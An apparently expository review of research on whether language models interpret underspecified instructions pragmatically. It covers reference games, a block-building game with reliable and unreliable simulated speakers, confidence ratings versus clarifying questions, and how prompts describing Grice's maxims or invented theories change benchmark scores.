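All the context in Wavelength fits into a sentence, whereas Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution*, tested models that take images as well as text. They used records of human games in which one player described one of three colour patches, or one of three grids of nine coloured squares, and the other player had to pick it out.

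One patch game closely resembles the three-object game used to explain RSA. The speaker says "orange", which is true of two patches, but people would rather call one of them "red" when they see it beside the other patches. A listener who considers what else the speaker could have said picks the other orange patch. The human player did this, but all four versions of the LLaVA model got it wrong.

The best of the nine models tested, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, was right on 87.5% of patches, against 90.0% for people. On grids it scored 66.5% against 92.7%, and no other model reached 50%. Part of the difficulty with grids had little to do with pragmatics. A description such as "middle square is purple" refers to a place inside a grid, but the models tended to choose whichever grid was in the position mentioned. When "middle" was the only position word in the dialogue, one version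 of LLaVA chose the middle grid 99.5% of the time, although that grid was correct in only about a third of cases. Junker and colleagues did not separate failures of pragmatic reasoning from other failures to use context, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the shortfall was due to literal listening.

They tested only models with downloadable weights, and a later model did much better on the grids. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) gave the same grids to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which was right in 91% of a sample of about 500 rounds. People had scored 92% across the full set, but they could question the speaker, while the model saw only the first description.

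The newer models were still too consistent. When the researchers asked for each answer five times, GPT-5-mini gave its majority answer 99% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did so 88% of the time, with an accuracy of 53%.

In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (2025), players repeatedly picked out unfamiliar shapes from descriptions. Models did far worse than people when they weren't given relevant earlier rounds as context, but improved dramatically over the game when they were. A test made of single, unconnected items may therefore underestimate a model that will work with the same user all day.

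### Judging an answer and producing one

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared 14 models as pragmatic listeners and speakers on the same items. As listeners, the models judged whether someone else's words were appropriate, and as speakers they had to produce appropriate words themselves. This kind of listening is a different skill from working out what an instruction asks for.

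The first task uses questions with a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" The speaker has to reject the assumption, and the listener has to judge whether a given answer rejects it. In the second task, the speaker chooses between words such as "a" and "the", and the listener judges a finished sentence. The third is a logic puzzle in which the speaker supplies a missing word and the listener judges whether the conclusion follows.

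Many models did better as listeners than as speakers. On the word-choice task, Qwen-3-14B judged 98% of sentences correctly but chose the right word 42% of the time. Success on an item as a listener did not reliably predict success on the same item as a speaker. On the word-choice task, many models did better as speakers on the items they had misjudged than on those they had judged correctly.

The pattern does not hold for the strongest models in the study. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but did slightly worse as judges, at 86% and 82%. On the logic puzzles, GPT-5 was perfect in both roles. Some of the other differences are due to formatting. Qwen-3-14B scored zero as a speaker on the puzzles because the scoring program could not parse any of its replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge there for much the same reason. The asymmetry is best understood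 as a common weakness of smaller and older models.

It still matters for tests of listening, because users need a model to come up with a good interpretation of their instructions, and multiple-choice questions only test whether it can recognise one.

### What a list of readings gives away

Multiple-choice options give the model a hint. Once Nate's wife's question appears above "She wants Nate to take the rubbish out", the model no longer has to infer on its own that she might have meant more than she said. Even the question "What might she be trying to convey?" suggests that there is an implied meaning to find. A builder told to "stack two blocks" isn't given a list of possible meanings that includes "red, like the last tower".

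Models can often supply such a list when someone asks for it. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) built systems in which a language model proposes possible readings or wordings and other components evaluate them. The proposals were reliably good, but the models were weaker at more theoretical judgments, such as which maxim a speaker had broken. Because these systems request alternatives every time, the result doesn't show whether a model given an ordinary instruction would look for a second reading without being asked.

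An open-ended test gives the model less of a hint. In AltPrag, one of the benchmarks used in *PragReST* (2026), the model has to write out the implied meaning itself. GPT-4.1 then compares the answers, so the score depends on its judgment. Sieker and Zarrieß found that model judges were more reliable on some tasks than on others, so a tester would need to check some verdicts by hand.

The answer key is also a problem, because the literal reading is always wrong in the items with labelled options that Hu and colleagues used. A model that avoided the literal option and ruled out the silly ones would do very well, but it would also interpret every remark as a request. To detect this, a test needs scenarios in which the speaker means the words literally. For example, Nate's wife might ask the same question with no rubbish in sight, because she wants to know whether to cook dinner for him.

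Finally, choosing a reading from a list doesn't require a model to detect the problem in the middle of a longer job or decide whether its confidence is high enough to act. A model that picks the right reading may still not act on it. Hu and colleagues warned against assuming from their results that models will behave pragmatically in applications.

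## Testing a model by what it does with an unclear instruction

Bila and colleagues designed their block game, Build What I Mean (March 2026), to measure what a model does with an instruction. The builder receives an instruction without a list of possible meanings, places its blocks, and then learns whether the result matches the structure the speaker had in mind.

### Two speakers

The builder works for two simulated speakers in turn, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each gives 20 instructions, of which eight are complete and 12 are underspecified (six omit a colour and six omit the number of blocks). When Pia omits a detail, it always matches the structure she has just described. Lisa's explicit words are as reliable as Pia's, but the details she omits match in only 4 of 12 cases. For example, if the speaker asks for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" to the left of them, Pia always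 wants two blue ones, while Lisa may want green.

The design comes from a study with people that Mayn (2026) describes in detail in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*. In a pilot, Lisa's counterpart broke the pattern every time, and some participants thought she was being uncooperative, though she was only meant to seem inattentive. Letting the pattern hold in a third of her unclear instructions mostly removed that impression. In the other two thirds, the missing colour was one of four other colours, and the missing height was one block more or less than the previous stack.

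A builder could do perfectly with Pia by always repeating the last colour, without thinking about her. Lisa's instructions test whether the builder can stop making an inference that keeps failing and still trust her words. People also adjust to individual speakers. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), a review of how people understand and produce language, describes experiments in which listeners learned how likely an event had to be before a particular speaker would say it "might" happen and, separately, that one speaker favoured "some" where another favoured "many". Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) tracked people's eyes to study what evidence changes a faster inference. On hearing "the big", listeners tend to look at an object that has a smaller counterpart in view, and earlier studies had suggested that this depends on how competent the speaker seems.

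Bila and colleagues turned the game into text for language models. The model receives the grid as coordinates, replies with a colour and position for every block, and then receives the correct answer. All earlier rounds stay in the conversation, so the model can learn about a speaker from its mistakes. The prompt contains no advice on filling gaps and no warning that one speaker is less reliable.

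The game has two versions. In the first, the model rates its certainty from 1 to 4 after each structure. The researchers ran 30 sessions of this version per model, with 40 instructions in each. In the second, the model gives no ratings but can ask questions, with a penalty for doing so. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

### What the models built

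All three models could do the basic task. When the instructions were complete, they built the right structure more than 95% of the time and gave average ratings above 3.85, whichever speaker they were working for.

On Pia's unclear instructions, GPT followed the context in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. A literal listener who picked among five colours at random would choose the last one only about 20% of the time. In Mayn's human study, 80 people followed the context on 86% of unclear instructions from the two speakers combined. More than half of their other structures were plain building errors, such as a gap between two stacks, so a figure below 100% does not necessarily mean that the builder interpreted the instruction differently.

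The models differed on Lisa's instructions. The ratings in this table are for unclear instructions only and come from the researchers' regression, a statistical model fitted to all the sessions.

| Model | Follows context, Pia | Follows context, Lisa | Average rating, Pia | Average rating, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 3.36 | 2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 3.35 | 3.25 |
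| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 2.92 | 2.62 |

GPT adapted the most. Its confidence fell as it worked with Lisa and recovered quickly when Pia took over, much as people's did. Gemini began to guess other colours and heights with Lisa, and some of its loss of confidence carried over to Pia. Mayn found a milder carry-over effect in people, whose confidence in the second speaker also depended on who had come first. Claude hardly reacted to the change of speaker. None of the models became less confident about Lisa's complete instructions, so those that lost confidence had correctly attributed the problem to what she left out.

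Choosing different blocks is a doubtful way to adapt to Lisa, though. The colour she leaves out matches the last one a third of the time, while each of the four other colours has about one chance in six. For heights, "the same", "one more" and "one fewer" each have about one chance in three. A builder who ignores the context with Lisa therefore halves the chance of getting a colour right and gains nothing on heights. The best strategy is to keep choosing the last colour while expecting to be wrong most of the time.

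Most people did roughly that. Claude made the best choices with Lisa but stayed too confident in them. GPT lowered its confidence sensibly but also gave up some guesses that were still its best. Some people also adjust too little. In a similar game with coloured shapes, Mayn found that about a quarter of the players did not adapt to their partners.

### What a question is worth

In the second version, the model may ask one question per instruction, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, gives a short correct answer. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5, so asking gives a higher expected score when the chance of guessing right is below 0.75. A builder who follows the context always guesses right with Pia but has only a 1/3 chance with Lisa. Guessing with Lisa therefore scores 20 × 1/3 − 10, or about −3.3 points on average, compared with 5 for asking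 first.

Over a session, a builder who never asks and always follows the context earns 200 points from Pia's 20 instructions. With Lisa, the same builder gets 12 right and 8 wrong, for 40 points. Asking about every unclear instruction earns 8 × 10 + 12 × 5 = 140 points with either speaker. The best simple policy is to follow the context with Pia and ask Lisa about every unclear instruction, which earns 200 + 140 = 340 points.

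The next table compares these policies with the models. The models' points follow from their accuracy and the number of questions they asked.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks about every unclear instruction | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
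| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

All three models scored lower than a builder who never asks questions and always repeats the last colour or height. Gemini came last despite being more accurate than GPT, because it lost points for asking nearly 24 questions a session and still built about one structure in seven wrong. Gemini had asked about nearly all the missing details, so they can't explain many of those errors. Accuracy in this version therefore also reflects how well a model places blocks after a short exchange. This affected GPT's result too, since it could have got 80% of structures right by following the context throughout, but it got fewer.

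Nobody could expect a model to score the full 340, because it has to find out which speaker is which. But it can find out cheaply, since every answer also reveals whether the context would have been enough. Suppose a builder starts with no idea how reliable a speaker's omissions are, and treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* answers in a row that match the context, the chance that the next one will match is

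(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

This is 0.75 after two matching answers and 0.8 after three. A builder could therefore ask Pia three questions, losing 15 points, and then stop. Lisa would pass the same check less than 2% of the time, so this builder would average about 325 points. Gemini received almost twelve answers from Pia in each session, all of which agreed with the context, and still kept asking questions.

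Claude questioned Lisa slightly more often, but this is weak evidence of adaptation. Bila and colleagues' totals imply only four sessions per model in this version, so the difference is 34 questions against 38. The larger contrast between a model that almost never asks and two that ask often is much less likely to be due to chance.

People in the original study could also ask questions, although they knew they would get no answer. Half never asked any. The 40 who asked at least once averaged 7.4 questions to the literal speaker and 5.5 to the pragmatic one. Bila and colleagues interpret this difference as a sensitivity that the models lacked. The comparison is only rough, because people only had to type a question and gained nothing by asking. They may have used the question box to register a doubt, whereas the models had to spend points to ask.

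### Stated confidence and action

Bila and colleagues conclude that models can detect an unreliable speaker without using that information. GPT is the clearest case because its ratings distinguished the speakers best, yet it never questioned Lisa. However, the ratings and the questions came from separate sessions, and asking a model for a rating may itself cause it to assess the speaker's reliability.

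The ratings are also not probabilities, so they don't translate directly into a decision to ask. A crude conversion treats 1 as no chance of being right and 4 as certainty. On that scale, asking and guessing are equally good at 0.75, and asking is better below it. GPT's averages become 0.79 for Pia and 0.58 for Lisa, so a builder with those beliefs should question only Lisa. Gemini's are 0.64 and 0.54, so its habit of questioning both speakers fits its ratings, and its mistake was to stay so unsure of Pia. Claude's are 0.78 and 0.75, almost exactly at the threshold. By this conversion, only GPT clearly failed to act on its stated confidence.

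The models' comments suggest another explanation. When the researchers asked them to compare the speakers, all three correctly said that Pia was easier to follow, but they also said that Lisa left out more, when both speakers had left out a detail 12 times. A builder who believes that omissions are the whole problem has no reason to treat the same omission differently depending on who made it. This mistake would lead to indiscriminate questions like Gemini's, though the comments may not reveal what actually drove the models' behaviour.

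Three other OpenAI models show a similar gap in a different task. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used records of a puzzle game in which a person describes pieces and a model has to find them among 24 similar ones. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one. As the descriptions became vaguer, all three models spread probability over more pieces, but they rarely asked for clarification. With the pieces shown as images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-4.1 picked the right piece in only 53% of its placements.

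One problem was that the models' stated uncertainty was a poor guide to their errors. Poelitz and colleagues considered a rule that flags a placement whenever the model's uncertainty is above its median. The rule would catch 57% to 68% of the wrong placements but would also flag 41% to 48% of the right ones. Adding look-alike pieces to the board raised errors from 19% to 50%, while the models' stated uncertainty hardly changed. When a model's first choice changed, the new choice was usually a look-alike, and the model was almost as confident as before. A model that asked for clarification only when its stated uncertainty was high would therefore have missed many of these errors.

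Models do act on their confidence in some settings. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. They measured each model's confidence, then repeated the questions with an added option to abstain. Lower confidence predicted abstention in all four models. The confidence a model stated in words helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities it assigned to its answers. In Gemma 3 27B, they also changed the internal activity associated with confidence. The model abstained less when they shifted this activity toward higher confidence and more when they shifted it toward lower confidence.

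That task makes it easier to act on a doubt than the block game does. The list of answers included the option to abstain, and the prompt advised the model that "It's better to be safe than sorry". In the block game, a model has to come up with the idea of asking, weigh the penalty for asking against its chances of being right, and keep track of which speaker it is dealing with. Kumaran and colleagues also left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of their analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time, so their result covers only models that abstained more often.

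A model's stated confidence may also reflect its commitment to an answer more than its chance of being right. That is the main finding of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), in which researchers showed models their own earlier answers, asked how likely each answer was to be correct, and separately let the models stand by it or abstain. If a high rating mostly means that a model will stick to its answer, the rating can help predict what the model will do and still be a bad reason to trust the result.

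People's judgements also don't always match their actions. Participants in one of Mayn's experiments rated ChatGPT's pragmatic abilities very highly, but when they interpreted its messages in a game, they drew fewer pragmatic inferences than they did with an adult human speaker. A tester who wants to know whether a model will ask before it acts should therefore give it the chance to ask and count its questions.

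### Limits of the block game

Bila and colleagues tested one kind of inference, in which a missing colour or number is assumed to be the same as the last one. They deliberately kept the wording simple and left out cues such as "another" or "one more", which would often make the meaning clear in a real conversation. A model that infers these missing details well might still miss an indirect request or misjudge how far an instruction extends.

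The game also deducts a fixed 5 points for each question, and the model is told this in advance. Outside a game, some interruptions are more disruptive than others, and nobody states how disruptive a question would be or how much damage a mistake would do. There is some evidence that agents take too little account of the possible damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* varied both how clearly an instruction identified its target and how much damage a wrong action could do. Unclear targets accounted for most of the actions on the wrong target, while cues about the possible damage had only a weak effect. A good score under a fixed deduction doesn't establish that a model would be more careful with a production server.

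The choice of models also limits the results. After a pilot, the researchers excluded DeepSeek-R1, which made too many errors on complete instructions and did not keep to the answer format. They also excluded Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1, which built about as accurately as the others but gave top confidence ratings throughout. The three remaining models were selected partly because they were less confident about unclear instructions, so their lower ratings on such instructions are weak evidence about models in general. The differences between Pia and Lisa are more informative, since the researchers do not list sensitivity to the speaker as a selection criterion.

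All three companies have since released newer models, and a model's family doesn't reliably predict how readily it asks questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions per model on underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. This order is nearly the reverse of the one in the block game, where Gemini asked most and GPT hardly at all. Both the releases and the tasks differ, so either could explain the change. When the models did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the task, when they could already have acted on a wrong guess.

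Some newer models handle ambiguity better, though not yet reliably. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard* ranks AI agents and has a separate score for tasks that require them to resolve an ambiguity. A task counts only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38% on these tasks and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 46%, compared with 80% on ordinary tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 42%, up from 36% for GPT-5, even though it did slightly worse on the ordinary tasks. Later models can also ask quite precise questions. In one run recorded for *AM-Bench*, GPT-Sol asked which company's transactions to look for, where to write the output and what format to use.

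The block game also gives the builder no way to state an assumption and carry on, which is a common response in ordinary work. Even if the builder could say "I've assumed you want red", Lisa couldn't correct it before the score was final. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tests research agents on incomplete requests, counts stating an assumption and carrying on separately from asking a question and from showing no sign of noticing the gap.

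How a model reports its choice can greatly affect whether people catch its mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded moves from the puzzle game. Those who saw only the model's usual messages accepted 78% of the wrong moves. A precise description of the chosen piece reduced this to 57%, with almost no effect on how many correct moves people accepted. Adding an expression of doubt to about half of the wrong moves lowered it to 36%, but the researchers had used the answer key to choose those moves. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, people accepted 50% of the wrong moves and also rejected more of the correct ones.

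### The claim that models listen literally

Pia's words alone leave the colour or the number unspecified. Without any advice on interpretation, three models from different companies still chose the detail that the context suggested in about 89% to 98% of cases. This refutes the blanket claim that language models listen literally. Evidence that one model does so in a particular task should be read as a finding about that model and that task.

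The result does not prove the opposite claim, that models reason about why a cooperative speaker chose certain words. Repeating the last colour could be a habit learned from text in which people rarely repeat what is obvious, and a builder with that habit would look pragmatic as long as Pia was speaking. GPT's response to Lisa is better evidence of more than a habit, because it became less confident about what she had left out but no less confident about what she had said. Even that could come from learning that it is risky to fill in what this speaker omits, without reasoning about what she is thinking.

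How literal or pragmatic a model seems also depends on whether it is allowed to ask questions. When Gemini had to build at once, it filled 88.8% of Pia's gaps from the context. When it could ask, it asked questions about 98% of them, as if the context had settled nothing. A tester would call Gemini a pragmatic listener after seeing only the first version, but might conclude that it can't draw the inference at all after seeing only the second.

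## Writing a prompt that asks for pragmatic reasoning

The easiest way to change how a model interprets language is to add advice to its prompt. The advice can be as short as the name of a theory or long enough to take the model through a calculation. Researchers have tried both, and several lengths in between, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025, and the most detailed prompt did not always work best.

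### From a name to a calculation

Suppose the builder has just finished a red tower and hears "Stack two blocks to the left of it". Each kind of prompt would add something different to that instruction.

| Kind of prompt | What it could contain for this order |
|---|---|
| Names a theory | "Interpret the order in line with Grice's theory." |
| Describes a theory | "Speakers normally give as much information as the listener needs. If something seems to be missing, work out what the speaker expects you to know already." |
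| Lists questions about the speaker | "What is the speaker trying to build? Which colours could they have named? Why might they have thought it unnecessary to name one?" |
| Walks through the RSA calculation | "List the possible colours and estimate how likely each was before the order. For each one, estimate how likely the speaker would be to leave it out. Multiply the two estimates and compare the results." |

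The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the box holds only red and green blocks, and the builder expects a new stack to repeat the last colour 80% of the time. The speaker could have said "two blocks", "two red blocks" or "two green blocks". With α at 1 and no penalty for longer orders, a speaker who wants red leaves the colour out with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or 0.44. A speaker who wants green does so with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or 0.17, because the short order would probably mislead the builder. The pragmatic listener combines these with its expectations:

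L1(red | no colour) = (0.8 × 0.44) / (0.8 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.17) ≈ 0.91

So the reasoning raises the builder's confidence in red from 80% to 91%, but only because the builder already expected red. If the builder starts with no idea which colour is likelier, both speakers leave the colour out equally often, and the builder's confidence stays at 50%.

### Exaggerated and rounded prices

Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) examined expectations and reasoning separately in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*. They gave three models the price scenarios that Kao and colleagues had used with people. In each scenario, someone buys a kettle, a watch or a laptop, and names a price when a friend asks whether it was expensive. The model then rates how likely the item is to have actually cost a given amount, such as $50. The prices ranged from about $50 to $10,000, in round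 and precise versions such as $1,000 and $1,001.

Besides recognising exaggeration, people take "$50" to mean roughly $50 but "$48" to mean exactly that, which linguists call the *pragmatic halo* effect.

The models differed from people on both exaggeration and rounding. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently gave more weight to exaggeration as the stated price rose, and it came closest to people on kettles. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro took implausible prices literally too often. People slightly favoured an exact reading of precise numbers, whereas all three models strongly favoured an exact reading of round ones. Reading round numbers exactly could also matter for instructions. An editor who asks for 500 words will usually accept 510, but one who asks for 487 probably has a space of exactly that size.

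The models also misjudged how buyers who exaggerate a price feel about it. In a second experiment, the researchers revealed the true price and asked how likely the buyer was to think it expensive. People gave higher ratings when the buyer had exaggerated the price than when the buyer had stated it accurately. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were too high in both cases and differed little between them. Gemini distinguished the two cases better, but its ratings were also too high. Claude gave higher ratings when the buyer had stated the price accurately, the opposite of what people did.

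In these failures, the models had enough information about prices but used it poorly when they had to interpret a remark. When the researchers asked directly how likely someone was to pay a given price for a kettle, and whether the buyer would find it expensive, the models' answers were close to people's. The researchers then put each model's answers into the RSA equations, and the results correlated with human interpretations at more than 0.9.

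That conclusion needs some qualification, because the researchers fitted two adjustable settings in the RSA equations to the human data but only rescaled the models' direct answers. The models also knew one input to the equations less well, which was what a speaker with a given aim would say. When the researchers used the models' estimates for that input as well, the correlations fell to between 0.76 and 0.80.

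Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether a prompt could close the gap by adding a worked example in which Anne says her new toaster cost $1,000. The full version contains reasoning about whether Anne wants to report the price or convey her attitude, a note that toasters hardly ever cost that much, and the conclusion that she is exaggerating. One shorter version covers only the speaker's goals, and another covers only the usual price of toasters. The table gives correlations with human interpretations, so higher is better.

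| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.410 | 0.528 | 0.365 |
| Example about the speaker's goals | 0.472 | 0.552 | 0.501 |
| Example with the full RSA reasoning | 0.579 | 0.558 | 0.603 |
| Example about usual prices | 0.700 | 0.596 | 0.774 |
| RSA computed outside the model, from its own estimates | 0.783 | 0.800 | 0.760 |

The full example helped GPT-4o-mini and Gemini a lot but barely helped Claude. The example about usual prices, although it leaves out the speaker's goals, helped every model more than the full example did.

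The wording of the examples may explain this. Both shorter versions work out the probability that the toaster cost $50, which is the kind of question used in the test, whereas the full version works out whether Anne thinks the toaster is expensive. The reasoning in the usual-prices example is also faulty. It describes $50 as a normal price and concludes that the true price was probably not the normal one, yet still gives $50 a probability of 0.75. A model that did well after reading this example probably learned to favour ordinary prices when the stated one is absurd, without needing the argument. The study did not include a condition with an answered example but no reasoning, which would have tested this.

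The result suggests reminding the model of the relevant facts before explaining how speakers think. In the block game, the prompt would say that new stacks usually keep the last colour.

### Naming a theory and describing it

A prompt writer can give general advice without knowing which facts will matter. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tested such advice on 520 of the multiple-choice items that Hu and colleagues had used. The items covered indirect requests, irony, metaphor, polite deceits and broken maxims. One prompt summarised Grice's maxims and told the model to reason in line with them. Another did the same for relevance theory, in which listeners look for the interpretation that tells them most for the least effort. Shorter prompts only named the theory. The baseline prompts told the model either to give only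 an answer or to think step by step first.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Grice named | Grice described | Relevance theory described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6% | 69.4% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 78.1% | 77.5% | 79.6% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.7% | 69.6% | 72.3% | 79.6% | 75.0% |
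| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 61.2% | 59.2% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1% | 59.2% | 63.5% | 65.6% | 60.4% |

Describing Grice's theory raised scores above both baselines in every model, by 3.5 to 9.6 points. Naming Grice added less than 3 points at best and lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B. With 520 items, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the small gains from naming Grice are weak evidence of an effect in any single model.

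#### Graph theory and invented theories

To check whether any impressive-sounding theory would work, Sato and colleagues told the models to think in line with graph theory, computational complexity theory or X-bar theory (an account of sentence structure). They also made up two theories of pragmatics. In one, an expression means whatever most people take it to mean. In the other, the meaning depends on the distance between the speakers, so anything said within 50 centimetres is a command. The averages below cover all six models.

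| Theory in the prompt | Named only | Described |
|---|---|---|
| Grice | 72.9% | 78.3% |
| Relevance theory | 72.8% | 77.0% |
| Invented theory of majority meaning | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| Invented theory of distance | 71.8% | 67.8% |
| Computational complexity | 67.9% | – |
| Graph theory | 66.9% | – |
| X-bar theory | 65.1% | – |

The baseline prompts averaged 71.1% when they asked for only an answer and 70.8% when they asked the model to think step by step. A general prompt to devise a plan and carry it out averaged 70.7%.

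The irrelevant theories made the models worse, so sounding authoritative is not enough. But an invented name worked almost as well as Grice's, and in three of the six models the name of the distance theory worked better than his. The models can't have been recalling a theory that doesn't exist. Both invented names contain "pragmatic" or "pragmatics", and that word may be almost enough for a model to infer that the question concerns implied meaning.

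Descriptions work differently because models use their content. When the researchers explained the nonsensical distance theory, phi-4's score fell from 80.4% to 67.8%, presumably because the model tried to apply it. The summary of Grice contains a useful instruction, which is to look for a mismatch between the words and the maxims, and then to suppose that the speaker means "something more or different than the literal meaning".

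In this test, the literal option is always wrong, so that sentence is close to a hint about the answers. The scores therefore can't show whether the description of Grice's theory made the models better at deciding when to look for an implied meaning or only more inclined to look for one. The controls also omit an obvious alternative, which is to tell the model, without any theory, that the speaker probably means something other than the literal words. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established why their method works.

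The effect of the prompts varied by kind of item. For indirect requests, which are the closest to instructions, the models averaged 81.5% when they only answered, 86.7% with Grice's name and 88.3% with the description, so most of the benefit came from the name. The description mattered more for irony, where the average rose from 58.2% to 67.3% with the name alone and to 75.3% with the description.

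But naming Grice lowered accuracy on polite deceits in all six models, from an average of 85.3% to 76.2%. In one such item, Henry switches off the television as his mother approaches and tells her he has been reading. Perhaps the mention of Grice leads models to treat speakers as cooperative, which makes them less likely to identify a lie. A prompt that improves average accuracy can still reduce it for a particular kind of speaker.

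### Worked examples for an agent that has to act

A model that has to carry out an instruction must choose the right interpretation and then act on it. In *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025), a model helps a partner reach a gem on a grid of walls, keys and locked doors. The partner, a simulated person called the principal, walks some way and then says something like "Can you pass me the blue key?" If a red door stands behind the blue door, the helper should bring a red key too.

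The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, with eight clear instructions, six incomplete ones and six ambiguous ones. They compared two prompts:

- The *commonsense prompt* explained the game and showed two solved problems, with the grid before and after.
- The *few-shot prompt* left out the grids but gave seven solved examples, each with the reasoning from the partner's movements and words to the gem they wanted.

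For comparison, 52 science and engineering students each worked through ten scenarios with almost the same information as in the commonsense prompt. They identified the partner's goal 80.4% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 10 of the 20 scenarios with the commonsense prompt and 17 with the few-shot prompt. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 12 to 16, and Gemma 3 27B from 1 to 6. The number of correctly ordered plans for the whole task, including the partner's next steps, rose from 5 to 15 for GPT-4o, from 11 to 14 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 1 to 6 for Gemma.

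Each of the 20 scenarios accounts for five percentage points, and only GPT-4o's improvements were statistically significant. The few-shot prompt also included instructions to check the answer against the grid, take the shortest route, apply theory of mind (reasoning about what another person thinks and wants), and infer the partner's gem even from an unclear instruction. Any of these could have helped, so we can't credit the whole gain to the worked examples.

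Saad and colleagues also asked the models to label each instruction as clear or unclear. The precision and recall they report imply that, with the commonsense prompt, all three models labelled all eight clear instructions as unclear. With the few-shot prompt, they still mislabelled four or five of them. The models were better at finding gaps than at recognising when nothing was missing, so an agent that asked about every gap it detected would be a nuisance.

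The game also rewards a helper for doing more than the partner asked. When the partner said "Can you unlock this red door?" and a blue door also blocked the way, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with the commonsense prompt often treated the request as an isolated task, and the researchers counted this as missing the partner's intention. Unlocking a second door does no harm in the game, but an agent with access to a company's servers could do harm by going beyond a request, so its examples should not teach it to do that.

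### Telling the model what the user wants

A prompt can state the user's purpose so that the model doesn't have to infer it. For *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages that a user might send to an assistant and sorted them into three classes by whether the user wanted information, wanted guidance on what to do, or was expressing a feeling. "I don't know how to start this assignment", for example, is a request for guidance. The *implicature-aware* prompt gave the model the message's class and instructions on how to respond, for instance with actionable steps. The baseline prompt didn't mention the classes.

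Five models answered under both prompts, and 84 people each rated 20 of the answers on a scale of 1 to 5, without seeing the two versions side by side. The raters gave the implicature-aware answers higher ratings for relevance and quality. For requests for guidance, the difference was 0.25 points in relevance and 0.40 in quality. For expressions of feeling, it was 0.36 in relevance and 0.33 in quality. For requests for information, neither difference was statistically significant.

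In a follow-up, 29 people compared pairs of answers and chose the implicature-aware one 67.6% of the time. The researchers took the ten pairs from cases where the earlier ratings differed by more than two points, so this figure overstates how often users in general would notice an improvement.

More importantly, the researchers supplied the correct class. An assistant in real use would have to infer it, which Hota and Jokinen had tested separately. GPT-4o chose the same class as most people for 26 of the 30 messages, but Mistral 7B managed only 16, Llama 2 7B 15 and GPT-3.5 10, which is no better than random guessing among three classes. People also disagreed with each other, and for one message the most popular class got only 43% of the votes. The ratings therefore measure how much it helps to know the user's purpose. The purpose is sometimes clear from the application, for example when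 the user has opened a form for reporting faults. If a weak model guesses the class, the advice could just as easily make the answer worse.

### Choosing a prompt

Many writers will first try asking the model to think step by step, since this needs no theory. In Sato and colleagues' test, this raised GPT-4o's score by 3.5 points, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 2.9, and made no difference on average. For recent models that reason before they answer, *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on what the listener has to infer. With more thinking, 30 of 40 open models became more literal about at least one of "some" and "or", accepting that "some" might mean "all" or that "or" might mean "both". GPT-5 chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 20.6 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. A few models, including DeepSeek-V4, became less literal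 with more thinking.

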